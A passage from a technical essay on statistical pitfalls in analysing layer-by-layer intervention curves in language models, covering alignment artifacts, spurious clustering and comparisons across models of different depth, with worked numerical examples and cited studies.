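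A large standard deviation doesn't prove that peaks are scattered. If 29% of prompts had a flat effect of 0.72 over the whole plateau and the rest had none, the mean would again be 0.21 and the standard deviation 0.33. Correlations between layers can tell these cases apart. When only the height varies, a prompt with a large effect at layer 12 also has a large one at layer 19, so the correlation across prompts is positive, and close to 1 if there is little noise. When narrow peaks are scattered, a prompt that peaks at layer 12 has almost no effect at layer 19. The average product of the two effects is then nearly zero, and the covariance is

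$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(S(12), S(19)\big) \approx 0 - 0.21^2 = -0.044.$$

Dividing by the variance of 0.104 gives a correlation of about −0.4. In the example, the correlation is 0.69 for adjacent plateau layers, 0.10 for layers two apart and −0.27 for layers three apart, and it levels off near −0.4 for layers four or more apart. The distance at which it turns negative roughly indicates the width of a single peak.

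Differences in peak height weaken the negative correlation by increasing the variance, but they can't remove it, because the product of two non-overlapping effects is near zero whatever their height. If heights vary by half their mean, the correlation is still about −0.3. A background that rises and falls across all layers from prompt to prompt is a bigger problem, because with a standard deviation of 0.21 it would cancel the negative covariance entirely.

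Scaling each curve to add up to 1 can also create negative correlations between layers, because a high value at one layer forces lower values elsewhere. With 12 layers of equal variance, the correlations average −0.09. It is safer to calculate them before scaling.

Principal component analysis summarizes the correlations between all layers at once by finding a few fixed curves whose weighted sums reproduce each prompt's curve. One component is enough if the curves differ only in height, but describing a narrow peak that moves between layers takes several. Gertheiss, Rügamer and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Data Analysis*, needed four components to explain 83% of the variation in runners' knee acceleration, and they note that the components partly reflect differences in timing.

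### Aligning the curves

A researcher can also shift the curves to line them up before averaging. In the 32-layer example, this recovers a bump of height 1 with a standard deviation of one layer, and the sizes of the shifts show how far the peaks scatter. Neuroscientists do this with repeated recordings of the same response. According to *A Population Coupling Model Identifies Reduced Propagation from V1*, the width of the peaks in an averaged visual response comes largely from differences in timing between trials, and the peaks become much narrower after alignment.

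The simplest way to align the curves is to line up the layers where they peak. This assumes that each curve has one clear peak and that the peak is the same feature in every prompt, which often isn't true. In Gertheiss and colleagues' data, the runners' curves differ in their number of maxima and minima, so matching these one to one doesn't work well. A prompt with two nearly equal peaks causes similar trouble, because a little noise determines which one the method uses.

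Aligning on external markers avoids some of this. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* stretched each trial so that eight events, including the appearance of an image, the start of a drawn stroke and the reward, occurred at the same times in every trial. Noise in the firing rates couldn't influence the alignment because the events came from the task and the animal's movements. Layer curves have no such events, but a separate measurement might provide a marker, such as the first layer at which the right answer can be decoded from the residual stream.

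James's method aligns curves by their moments, which include the centre and squared width from the variance split. Moving a curve by $a$ layers adds $a$ to its centre, and stretching it by a factor $b$ multiplies its squared width by $b^2$, so matching these values determines how far to shift and stretch each curve. The researcher chooses how to weight the layers when computing the moments. Weighting by a high power of the curve's height emphasises the peak, while weighting by the absolute slope emphasises layers where the curve changes, which suits steps. Moment alignment doesn't need a clear peak, but it assumes that the curves have a common shape. If all prompts have peaks at layers 12 and 18 but the relative heights vary, the curves' centres differ, and aligning the centres would misalign peaks that were already aligned.

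More flexible methods stretch some parts of a curve and compress others until it resembles a target, usually the current average. The researcher then recalculates the average and repeats the process. James points out that the first average can be a misleading target if the curves are badly misaligned. These methods can also cause what statisticians call pinching. Marron and colleagues took two bumps that were already aligned but differed in height, and looked for the stretching that minimized the squared difference between them. The method squeezed the region where they differed into a narrow spike, which reduced the measured difference from 0.500 to 0.024.

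Elastic alignment avoids pinching by comparing a transformed version of the slope,

$$q(t) = \operatorname{sign}\big(x'(t)\big)\sqrt{|x'(t)|}.$$

The area under $q^2$ is the total distance the curve moves up and down. Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis doesn't change that total, so the method can't remove a difference in height by squeezing it into a narrow interval.

But elastic alignment assumes that differences in width are unimportant. It can stretch a narrow peak into a broad bump of the same height and treat the two as the same curve. This discards the within-prompt width a researcher wants to measure, or at least moves it into the record of how much each curve was stretched. Matching squared widths by moments has the same drawback. To measure width, a researcher should therefore only shift the curves. Marron and colleagues note that ordinary squared distance works well with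 pure shifts if it is divided by the length of the overlap, so that two curves don't seem similar just because they barely overlap.

If stretching is needed for another purpose, a simple form may be enough. *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings* (Williams, Poole and colleagues, 2020) found that a stretching function made of a few straight segments is often enough to align neural recordings.

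### Einstein from noise

Alignment can create the peak that a researcher is looking for. Suppose the curves contain only independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 over 12 layers. If we shift each curve so that its highest layer is in the middle and then average the curves, the middle value will be about 1.63, the expected maximum of the noise, and the other values will average about −0.15. The averaged curve therefore has a one-layer peak, which looks cleaner as we add prompts.

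Electron microscopists call this effect "Einstein from noise", after a demonstration described in *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026). A computer shifts images of pure noise to match a photograph of Einstein as closely as possible, and their average is a recognizable Einstein. The problem was central to a dispute that began in 2013, when researchers published the structure of an HIV molecule and critics asked whether the researchers' microscope images contained the molecule at all.

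Balanov and colleagues explain the resemblance by breaking the image into waves. As the number of noise images grows, the positions of the waves in the average converge to those in the template, with a mean squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of images. The positions determine where edges and contours appear. The strengths of the waves need not match, but for long signals whose strength is spread evenly enough over many waves, they do, and the average approaches the whole template multiplied by

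$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ the number of points. With only 32 layers this overstates the effect. It gives 2.63, compared with an actual 2.07 for a template that is a single-layer spike.

They also prove that the average correlates positively with the template for much more general kinds of noise. Aligning layer curves can therefore seem to confirm either hypothesis, because the same noisy curves will tend to average to a narrow bump or to something broad, depending on whether the template was a narrow bump or a broad block.

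Averaging over every possible shift instead of choosing the best one doesn't solve the problem. In *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026) studied an algorithm that gives each shift a probability, uses those probabilities as weights in the average, and repeats with the new average as the template. On pure noise, in the limit of unlimited data, the waves keep the original template's positions at every round. Their strengths shrink slowly, and a wave that starts at strength 1 still has about 7% of that strength after 100 rounds.

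To fix this, the researcher can split each prompt's repeats in half, as when measuring a peak's height. They estimate the shift from one half, apply it to the average of the other half, and then average over prompts. Noise in the second half is unrelated to the shift, so pure noise averages to zero and a flat curve stays flat. A real peak survives, but errors in the shifts blur it, just as differences in peak depth between prompts do, so the method tends to make peaks look too broad.

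The split has to be between repeats of the same prompt. Splitting the prompts into two groups wouldn't help, because each prompt in the second group would still need its own shift.

Comparison with scrambled data is another safeguard. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* reports that sorting neurons by peak time produced bands of activity in the real recordings but not in shuffled ones. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* shifted each neuron's spikes by a random amount, after which the order of the peaks in 10-second trials no longer predicted their order in 5-second trials. *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing* scrambled each neuron's data 2,000 times and required the peak of its average activity to exceed 95% of the peaks produced this way. For a layer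 curve, the equivalent is to rotate each repeat by a random number of layers within the plateau, average the repeats and record the highest value. This preserves the shape of each repeat but removes any consistent peak position across repeats.

When single curves are too noisy to align at all, the researcher can work with quantities that don't depend on the shift. One is the product of a curve's values $k$ layers apart, summed over layers and averaged over prompts:

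$$C(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_l S_i(l)\,S_i(l+k).$$

Moving a curve sideways leaves this sum unchanged, as long as the curve stays within the model's layers. In the 32-layer example, $C(6)$ is nearly zero because no prompt has sizeable effects six layers apart. In the flat alternative, $C(6)$ is 56% of $C(1)$. Taking the two factors in each product from different halves of the repeats keeps noise from adding to the products.

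Balanov and colleagues note that statistics of this kind can recover the full shape of a signal even when nobody can estimate the individual shifts. But the number of observations must grow faster than the inverse cube of the signal-to-noise ratio, so halving that ratio requires at least about eight times as many observations. Distinguishing a narrow curve from a broad one is much easier than recovering a curve's full shape.

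### Backward learning curves

Psychologists have long used backward learning curves, which Smith and Ell credit to Hayes, to align learners by when they first reach a criterion. Block 0 is the block in which each learner first reaches it, and researchers average across learners block by block in both directions from there. Smith and Ell used blocks of six trials and set the criterion at five out of six correct (83%), sustained over a long run. In one of their two experiments, accuracy averaged 56% before the criterion and 97% after it.

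The method uses the same answers to locate the criterion and to plot the curve. The block just before the criterion can't contain five or six correct answers, because the run would then have begun earlier, and the blocks just after it must contain at least five. Suppose a learner has a constant 75% chance of answering correctly and happens to meet the criterion. The block before it will average 59% and the blocks in the run 89%, so the curve will show a sudden jump of 30 percentage points even though the learner learned nothing.

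Smith and Ell measured this bias by simulating 676 artificial learners 10,000 times each. The learners combined 26 levels of true accuracy before the criterion (50% to 75%) with 26 levels after it (75% to 100%). Those who matched people's scores, about 55% before the criterion and 96% after it, had true accuracies of about 56% and 96%. The bias was negligible because learners rarely get five out of six right when they are close to chance, or fewer than five when they are close to perfect. The jump in Smith and Ell's data was therefore real, but the bias would not have been negligible for learners who started at 75%.

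Aligning layer curves on the first layer above a threshold has the same weakness. With a flat effect of 0.21, noise of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, the layers before the crossing average 0.18 and the crossing layer averages 0.35. The next layer averages 0.21, the true effect, because it played no part in the selection. If the effect had really stepped up, that layer would have stayed high too. A researcher can measure the size of this bias on simulated data, as Smith and Ell did.

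Learners also differ in how much data they have on either side of the criterion. *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments* aligned participants on their last block and analysed the last five. Several participants had finished in fewer than five, so the study filled the gaps with results from the last available block, which adds flat stretches that are not in the participants' data. Aligning prompts on their peaks leaves similar gaps, because a prompt that peaks at layer 3 has only a few layers before its peak. It is better to leave these gaps empty and show how many prompts contribute at each distance from the peak.

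Finally, a backward curve cannot include learners who never reach the criterion. In a study of layer curves, the corresponding prompts are those without a clear peak. Dropping these prompts would sharpen the aligned average by removing the cases in which many layers may matter, so a researcher should report how many there are and plot their average separately.

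## Grouping prompts by the shape of their curves

The variance split measures how far apart the centres of the prompts' curves lie, but not how they are distributed. The centres might fall into a few groups, for example if memorized phrases depend on early layers and facts on later ones. A researcher could then replace the plateau with one curve for each kind of prompt. Or the centres might be spread continuously over depth, so that any division into groups would be arbitrary. Clustering algorithms, which group similar curves together, return groups in either case, so their output alone is not evidence that the groups are real.

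### Scaling the curves and measuring distance

Unless the curves are on a common scale, an algorithm may separate strong effects from weak ones instead of grouping prompts by the shape of their curves. Suppose one prompt has a bump of height 0.5 at layer 12, another has a bump of height 1.5 at the same layer, and a third has a bump of height 0.5 at layer 20. Let $A$ be the sum of the squared values of a bump of height 1. If we measure the distance between two curves by summing their squared differences over all layers, the two prompts that peak at layer 12 are $(1.5-0.5)^2A = A$ apart. The two prompts with bumps of height 0.5 are only $(0.5^2+0.5^2)A = 0.5A$ apart, so an algorithm would pair those two even though they peak eight layers apart.

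Dividing each curve by its total effect solves this problem, but it also magnifies the noise in prompts with a small total effect, which can then form a meaningless group. Setting a minimum total effect helps here too.

Let $w_i(l)$ be the scaled curve of prompt $i$, which adds up to 1. The layer-by-layer distance between two prompts is

$$D^2_{ij} = \sum_l \big(w_i(l) - w_j(l)\big)^2.$$

This distance measures only how much the curves overlap. For bumps with a standard deviation of one layer, the squared distance is 22% of its value for non-overlapping bumps when the shift is one layer, 63% when it is two, and 98% when it is four. A peak at layer 12 is therefore about as far from a peak at layer 16 as from one at layer 30. An algorithm sorting peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20 into two groups might put 12 and 20 together, because a little noise is enough to change the grouping.

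The earth mover's distance avoids this. It treats each curve as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting the amount moved times the number of layers it travels. If $F_i(l)$ is the sum of $w_i$ over all layers up to and including $l$, the distance is

$$W_{ij} = \sum_l \big|F_i(l) - F_j(l)\big|.$$

Two identical bumps four layers apart have a distance of 4, and two bumps eight layers apart have a distance of 8.

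Because distant layers count for more, a weak background can distort the result. If two prompts have the same bump of height 1 at layer 12 in a 32-layer model, and one also has 0.02 added at every layer, the earth mover's distance between them is about 1.6, as if one peak had moved by more than a layer and a half. As with the variance split, it's best to subtract the background first. Negative effects also need separate treatment, because the earth mover's distance requires non-negative values.

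Curves with two peaks are another weak point. A prompt with half its effect at layer 12 and half at layer 20 is 4 away from a prompt with a single peak at layer 12, 16 or 20. The layer-by-layer distance does better because it places the two-peaked prompt closer to the prompts with peaks at layers 12 and 20 than to the one with a peak at layer 16. If both distances give similar groups, the result probably doesn't depend on these weaknesses.

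A group's medoid, the prompt whose curve has the smallest total distance to the others in the group, is a safer summary than a layer-by-layer average. Averaging would blur any remaining differences in depth and could produce a small plateau in the group's curve.

Many methods for clustering curves start by aligning them. Zhang and Parnell (2022), in *Review of Clustering Methods for Functional Data*, found that most methods leave sideways shifts to a separate step before clustering, and only a few handle them during clustering. Aligning layer-sensitivity curves first would remove the differences in depth that the researcher wants to group by, so any alignment should come after grouping, within each group.

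### Three groups and an even spread

Suppose a dataset has three equal-sized groups of prompts, whose curves peak at layers 12, 16 and 20. Each prompt's curve is a bell curve of height 1 with a standard deviation of two layers. At layer 14, the effect is 0.607 for prompts that peak at layer 12 or 16 and 0.011 for those that peak at layer 20, so the average is (0.607 + 0.607 + 0.011) / 3 = 0.41.

In a second dataset, the bumps have the same shape, but their peaks are spread evenly over the 11 layers from 11 to 21. The two averaged curves are very similar:

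| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Even spread | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The average curve for the three groups is nearly flat from layer 12 to layer 20, and it never differs from the average curve for the even spread by more than 0.04. The variance split doesn't distinguish the datasets either, since 73% of the variance is between prompts for the three groups and 71% for the even spread.

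An algorithm that has to form three groups will find peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20 in the first dataset. In the second, it might group layers 11–14, 15–17 and 18–21. Their centres, at layers 12.5, 16 and 19.5, are almost the same as those of the real groups in the first dataset. The division also looks successful because it accounts for 89% of the variance in peak depth.

### Choosing the number of groups

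Adding groups always improves the fit, so the test is whether it improves the fit more than it would in data without groups. Suppose the measured peak depths in the three-group dataset scatter around their true values with a standard deviation of half a layer. The table shows how much of the variance in peak depth remains within groups.

| Number of groups | Three real groups | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
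| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 27% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6% |

With three groups, the remaining variance is about five times smaller in the grouped data than in the even spread. The gap statistic makes a similar comparison, between the logarithm of the variance within groups and its average in simulated data that have no groups. The usual rule is to stop at the first number of groups for which adding another doesn't improve the gap. In this example, two groups fit the grouped data slightly worse than they fit the even spread, so the rule would stop at one group and miss all three. Plotting the gap over a range of group counts is safer.

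Without such a comparison, some popular methods find groups even in data that has none. *M3C*, a study of clustering methods for biological data, tested one that clusters many random subsamples and records how often each pair of items ends up together. *M3C* reports that on simulated data without groups, the results became more consistent as the number of groups rose, so the method chose ten, the largest number tested. Another method chose two for the same data.

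### Testing whether the groups are real

A common check is to cluster two halves of the prompts separately, assign each prompt in the second half to the nearest group from the first, and count how often this matches the second half's own grouping. Low agreement is a clear warning against trusting the groups. *Omada*, which presents a tool for clustering measurements of gene activity, reports an average stability of 45% and a maximum of 55% on simulated data with only one class. It recommends at least 60%, while 80–90% counts as very strong.

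High agreement is less informative for layer curves than for data that vary similarly in many directions. Such data can be divided in many equally good ways, so the groups change from sample to sample. But when peaks are spread evenly along a single axis, depth, the one best way to divide them into three groups is to cut the range into thirds. If each cut differs by 0.3 layers between the two halves of the evenly spread dataset, only about 5% of the prompts change groups, so these arbitrary groups would pass the test with a stability of about 95%.

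Counting the prompts near the borders is more useful, because few prompts lie between real groups. In the three-group dataset, with a scatter of half a layer, the borders lie at layers 14 and 18, and only about 3% of the prompts peak within one layer of either. In the evenly spread dataset, where the borders are arbitrary, about 36% do.

This test needs precise peak depths. With a measurement error of two layers, the histogram of measured depths in the three-group dataset would have the same nearly flat shape as the averaged curve, and the gaps would disappear. Averaging more repeats for each prompt would restore the gaps, but adding more prompts would not.

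To test whether a gap could be due to chance, a researcher can simulate prompts whose peak depths follow a smooth distribution without gaps, fitted to the real depths. The simulated curves should have the same widths, heights and noise as the real ones. The researcher then repeats the whole grouping procedure, including choosing the number of groups, on many simulated datasets and counts how often as few prompts fall near the borders between groups as in the real data.

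Even when all prompts have the same flat curve, noise can also create groups by bringing together prompts whose errors happen to be high at the same layer. As with false peaks, the remedy is to form the groups using half of each prompt's repeats and plot the other half.

### Spurious classes in skewed data

Social scientists have long argued over a similar problem with growth mixture models, which sort people into classes by how something such as depression or reading ability changes over time. Each class has its own average trajectory, and the standard model assumes that individuals are normally distributed around it. In 2003, Bauer and Curran warned that these models can find several classes in a single population if the measurements aren't normally distributed. If the distribution is skewed, for example, a second class can improve the fit just by covering the long tail.

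Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues repeated the test with Bauer and Curran's growth model in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (2020). They simulated 500 datasets for each condition, each with a single group of people measured on five occasions, and fitted models with one and two classes. The table shows how often, in the standard model, two classes wrongly scored better than one on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

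| People per dataset | No skew | Skewness of 1 | Skewness of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

Larger samples prevented the error of selecting a false second class when the data were normally distributed, but the largest samples made it almost certain when the data were skewed, because the criterion became better at detecting that a single normal class didn't fit. The error never occurred under this criterion when the model allowed skewness and heavy tails within each class.

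Muthén, in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, replied to Bauer and Curran that researchers should test whether the chosen model fits the data, as well as whether two classes fit better than one. In Bauer and Curran's strongly skewed data, the false two-class model produced much less skewness than the data had. A test based on this difference rejected the model essentially every time with 600 people and 67–77% of the time with 200. When the skew was mild, the test lacked the power to reject the model, even with 600 people.

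Layer-sensitivity data are often skewed. A few prompts may respond much more strongly than the rest, or most peaks may lie near layer 12 with a tail reaching layer 25. Fitting a mixture of normal distributions could then split the tail off as a separate group. To check for this, one can fit a single skewed distribution and compare it with the mixture, or repeat the clustering on a transformed scale, such as the logarithm of the effect, and see which groups remain.

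In the body mass index data in *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data*, only the largest class was robust to a change of scale. It contained 88% of the people on the original scale and 75% after a log transformation, with a very similar trajectory in both cases, but the smaller classes were different.

Muthén also recommends using other information about the people being sorted, such as their background or what happens to them later. Background information should be included in the model, where it helps to find the right number of classes, and the classes should then differ as theory predicts. For prompts, the extra information could be topic, length or whether the answer is a memorized phrase. But he points out that a link with an outside variable doesn't prove that the classes exist. If peak depth increases continuously with prompt length, the late-peaking group will contain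 longer prompts wherever the border falls. A researcher should therefore check whether length also predicts peak depth within each group. If it does so equally strongly, the groups add little to the continuous relationship.

### Memorized text and facts in GPT-2

In GPT-2 XL, the curves look considerably different when prompts are sorted by type. This was tested on about 40 prompts, using the tracing method of Meng and colleagues with noise added to a single token. Restoration at the noised token works in the early layers, then stops working at about the depth where restoration at the last token starts to work. At that depth, attention carries the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

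The handover takes place mostly around layers 10 to 15 for memorized text and around layer 30 for facts, such as the capital of Wales. Within memorized text, it takes place at roughly layers 7 to 13 for strings such as the digits of pi, and at layers 15 to 22 for ordinary English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia".

Averaging the curves of all these prompts would hide the difference. If the three types were equally common and their curves at the last token stepped up at layers 10, 18 and 30, with some variation within each type, the average curve would look like a gradual transfer over more than 20 layers.

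The prompt types were fixed in advance, so they can't be an artifact of a clustering algorithm. But the factual prompts also tend to have more tokens between the noised word and the end, and the model is usually less sure of the answer. In checks on a few prompts, the number of tokens had little or no effect. Confidence is harder to separate from memorization, because memorized text is nearly always easy to predict. The English phrases also fall between the other two types, as they would if the handover just came later for harder prompts. Telling three groups from a continuous range would require the individual handover depths of many more prompts.

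A dataset can contain such a mixture even if every prompt seems to test the same ability. In CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) found about 510 prompts that the model probably answered by heuristics based on superficial cues, and about 478 that may reflect exact recall. The model may have guessed on some prompts in either group, because the method for detecting guesses didn't work on this dataset. Comparing the layer curves of the two groups would show whether the difference between them affects the averaged curve.

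Different tokens within one answer may also need separate curves. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) decoded the residual stream at each layer and recorded where the model's eventual choice first ranked highly. Function words, such as "the" and "of", did so at much earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In multi-token factual answers, such as "New York City", the first token did so at a later layer than the rest. These depths show where an answer becomes readable, not which layers it depends on, but they suggest useful ways to group tokens in an intervention study.

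### Even updates in Pythia-410M

Grouping can also confirm that the average reflects the individual curves. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the residual stream vector before and after each layer, computing a separate curve for each of about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, the averaged curve is high at the first and last layers and nearly flat in between.

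To see whether individual tokens follow this pattern, Liu and colleagues reduced the curves to their first two principal components and found two clusters, which they compared with two idealized curves. In the even curve, each of the 22 middle layers turns the vector by 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees. In the early-stopping curve, six of them do so and the other 16 do nothing. The cluster near the even curve contained 99.6% of the tokens, and the other contained 0.4%. The plateau therefore describes almost every token, and isn't an average of tokens that each change sharply at a different depth.

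The tokens that Liu and colleagues checked in the small cluster were the first tokens of documents. But first tokens can't account for the whole cluster, because the sample had only 4,800 documents, and 4,800 is about 0.24% of two million tokens. Results were similar for the other Pythia models and the Qwen2.5 models. In the OPT models, the two clusters lay very close together, and the split depended on a chosen cut-off, which put 1.3% of OPT-13B's tokens in the small cluster.

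The clusters also can't rule out moderate peaks in single tokens. The two idealized curves differ by 0.45 radians at each of 16 layers, so the distance between them is $0.45\sqrt{16} = 1.8$ radians. If a token had twice the usual angle at one layer, its curve would be only 0.45 radians from the even curve, and the token would still belong to the large cluster. A better way to look for such peaks would be to group tokens by the layer where the angle is largest and measure that angle on separate data.

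The angle measures change in the hidden state, not sensitivity to an intervention. A layer may rotate the hidden state a long way in a direction that no later layer uses, or make a small change that decides the answer. A token's hidden state could therefore turn by similar angles at every middle layer while its layer-sensitivity curve has a sharp peak.

Liu and colleagues have further reasons for thinking that the middle layers do similar work. In deeper models, each middle layer turns the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last layers turn it about as much as before. Successive updates point in largely unrelated directions, which they would not expect if the layers followed a smooth path. They suggest that many layers estimate the same overall transformation and that their errors partly cancel, as in an average of independent measurements.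 The part of the loss that depends on depth would then fall in inverse proportion to the number of layers. In their fit to about 200 results from models of different sizes, it fell in inverse proportion to the number of layers raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with this prediction. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues also restored one hidden state at a time in Pythia-12B, for a single prompt about the Space Needle. Two groups of layers stood out, and the recovery fluctuated from layer to layer within each. They take this as a sign that the knowledge is distributed within each group. But they restored the whole residual stream at a token, so the broad regions could come from information persisting across layers.

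### Grouping prompts by circuit

A circuit is the set of attention heads, MLPs and connections between them that a model uses for a task. Researchers can group prompts by their circuits without looking at the layer curves, then check whether the groups peak at different depths. If they do, the difference can't have come from sorting the curves by depth.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task described earlier, in which the model has to name the person John gave a drink to. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of connections the two didn't have in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate clusters, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording of the sentence.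 One head in GPT-2 small was central to both clusters but received different signals in each. Patching that head's layer could give similar curves for both name orders, so comparing circuits can reveal differences that layer curves don't show.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that averaging is a problem for circuit discovery too, because a circuit that works well can combine two mechanisms. They mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object is in which box and extracted a single circuit from the average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this circuit reproduced 92% of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70% on the boxes, although the circuit for either task alone largely failed on the other.

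Rai and colleagues then clustered prompts by how much each connection contributed to the output and compared the results with random groups of prompts. The clusters separated different tasks completely. Within a task, they were most useful for seven pairs of prompt variants whose circuits failed on each other's prompts. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently do better than random grouping. The gap statistic split the smaller mixtures into too many groups, so the researchers set the number of clusters themselves.

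Some of their circuits vary gradually. When they changed which of eight boxes the question was about, the circuits for neighbouring positions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first position and the eighth. Prompts about the third and fourth positions were scattered across several clusters, as we would expect when an algorithm divides a continuous range into groups.

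## Comparing models with different numbers of layers

Averaging over models can blur sharp peaks, just as averaging over prompts can. Studies that compare models usually plot effects against relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers in the model. Layer 12 of a 24-layer model and layer 24 of a 48-layer model both have a relative depth of 0.5. This works if each stage of the computation takes up the same fraction of the layers in every model. If it doesn't, peaks from the same stage can appear at different relative depths, and averaging will blur them.

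### Where a peak could move in a deeper model

Suppose every prompt produces a sharp peak at layer 12 of a 24-layer model. The table shows where the peak would be in two deeper models under four rules.

| Rule | 24 layers | 48 layers | 96 layers | Relative depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched in proportion | 12 | 24 | 48 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fixed from the first layer | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
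| Fixed from the last layer | 12 | 36 | 84 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Stretched only in the middle | 12 | 21 | 39 | 0.5, 0.44, 0.41 |

The last rule assumes that the first six and last two layers do the same jobs in every model, and that deeper models only spread the work in between over more layers. This is plausible if assembling words from tokens and choosing the next token take a fixed number of layers. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that only the middle layers take smaller steps in deeper models.

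Under each rule, the peak layer $p$ is a linear function of the number of layers $L$:

$$p(L) = \alpha + \beta L, \qquad \frac{p(L)}{L} = \beta + \frac{\alpha}{L}.$$

The peak's relative depth is the same in all models only if $\alpha$ is zero. A peak at a fixed distance from the first layer has $\beta = 0$, and one at a fixed distance from the last layer has $\beta = 1$ and a negative $\alpha$. In the middle-stretching example, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.375$. A researcher can estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by fitting a line to the peak layers of several models, but needs at least three different layer counts to check whether a line fits. Models with the same number of layers but different parameter counts are a useful control, because layer count can't explain a difference in their peak layers.

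If the peak stays at layer 12 in all three models, pooling them on relative depth creates a spread that no single model has. The relative depths 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a standard deviation of 0.16, which is 7.5 layers in the 48-layer model. If each prompt's bump has a standard deviation of one layer and the models count equally, differences between models account for 97% of the pooled variance.

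Averaging three models by relative depth would still give three separate bumps, but with more models the bumps merge. When every prompt in models with 24, 28, 32, 36, 40 and 48 layers has an effect of 1 at layer 12, the averaged curve is a broad hump between 0.19 and 0.31 high, from relative depth 0.25 to 0.5. Plotting by layer number causes the opposite problem if the stages stretch in proportion to the number of layers, because peaks at the same relative depth then fall at different layers, such as 12, 24 and 48, and look like scatter.

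Splitting the variance within each model first is therefore safer. Dividing by the number of layers shrinks the variance within prompts and the variance between prompts by the same factor, so the choice of axis affects the variance between models but not the between-prompt share.

### Interpolating onto a common grid

Models with different numbers of layers have measurements at different relative depths, so averaging their curves requires a common set of points. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text read values from bar charts, uses 101 equally spaced points. It numbers the layers from 0 and defines relative depth as $\ell/(L-1)$, so that the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. Between two layers, the curve follows a straight line:

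$$\tilde R(d) = (1-\lambda)\,R(\ell) + \lambda\,R(\ell+1),$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the way from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$ at which the grid point $d$ lies.

Other studies number the layers from 1 and divide by $L$, which puts the first layer of a 24-layer model at 0.04 instead of 0. This small difference matters when someone combines results from several studies and the peaks are only a layer or two wide.

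After interpolation, an effect confined to one layer becomes a triangle with a base of $2/(L-1)$. The base is 0.087 wide with 24 layers, 0.043 with 48 and 0.021 with 96, so a one-layer peak looks about four times narrower in the 96-layer model than in the 24-layer model. If the number of layers involved grew in proportion to depth, the effect would span four layers in the 96-layer model, and the peak would look about as wide in both. Two peaks of equal width on a relative axis therefore suggest that the deeper model uses more layers, so it helps to report widths in layers as well.

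A grid can also miss the top of a narrow peak. In a 96-layer model, layer 12 lies at 12/95 = 0.126, between the grid points 0.12 and 0.13. A one-layer peak of height 1 then appears as 0.40 at 0.12 and 0.65 at 0.13, which makes the deeper model look less sensitive. A finer grid fixes this. Interpolating 24 measurements to 101 points also adds no information, so a test that treats the points as independent will overstate the agreement between two models. Peak depths and widths should be measured on the original layers.

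A coarser approach is to divide each model into thirds. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, did this with eleven Llama and Qwen models of 16 to 80 layers. The models had to learn whether "left" or "right" was the correct response to each of four nonsense words, while all the correct responses occasionally reversed without warning. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake can answer correctly for words it hasn't seen under the new rule.

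Zeng and Wang trained the models to represent the current rule in a more regular way, applying the training objective to one third of the layers at a time. Accuracy on the first test of inference rose by 0.048 for the lower third, 0.166 for the middle and 0.206 for the higher. The confidence intervals for the middle and higher thirds overlap widely, so the average is close to flat across the upper two thirds of the layers. Some models may have gained mainly from the middle third and others from the higher one. Small misalignments between models matter less when layers are grouped into thirds, but the comparison still relies on the assumption that layers at the same relative depth correspond. A peak fixed at layer 12 would fall in the middle third of a 24-layer model and the lower third of a 48-layer one.

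### Patching curves from nine Qwen3 models

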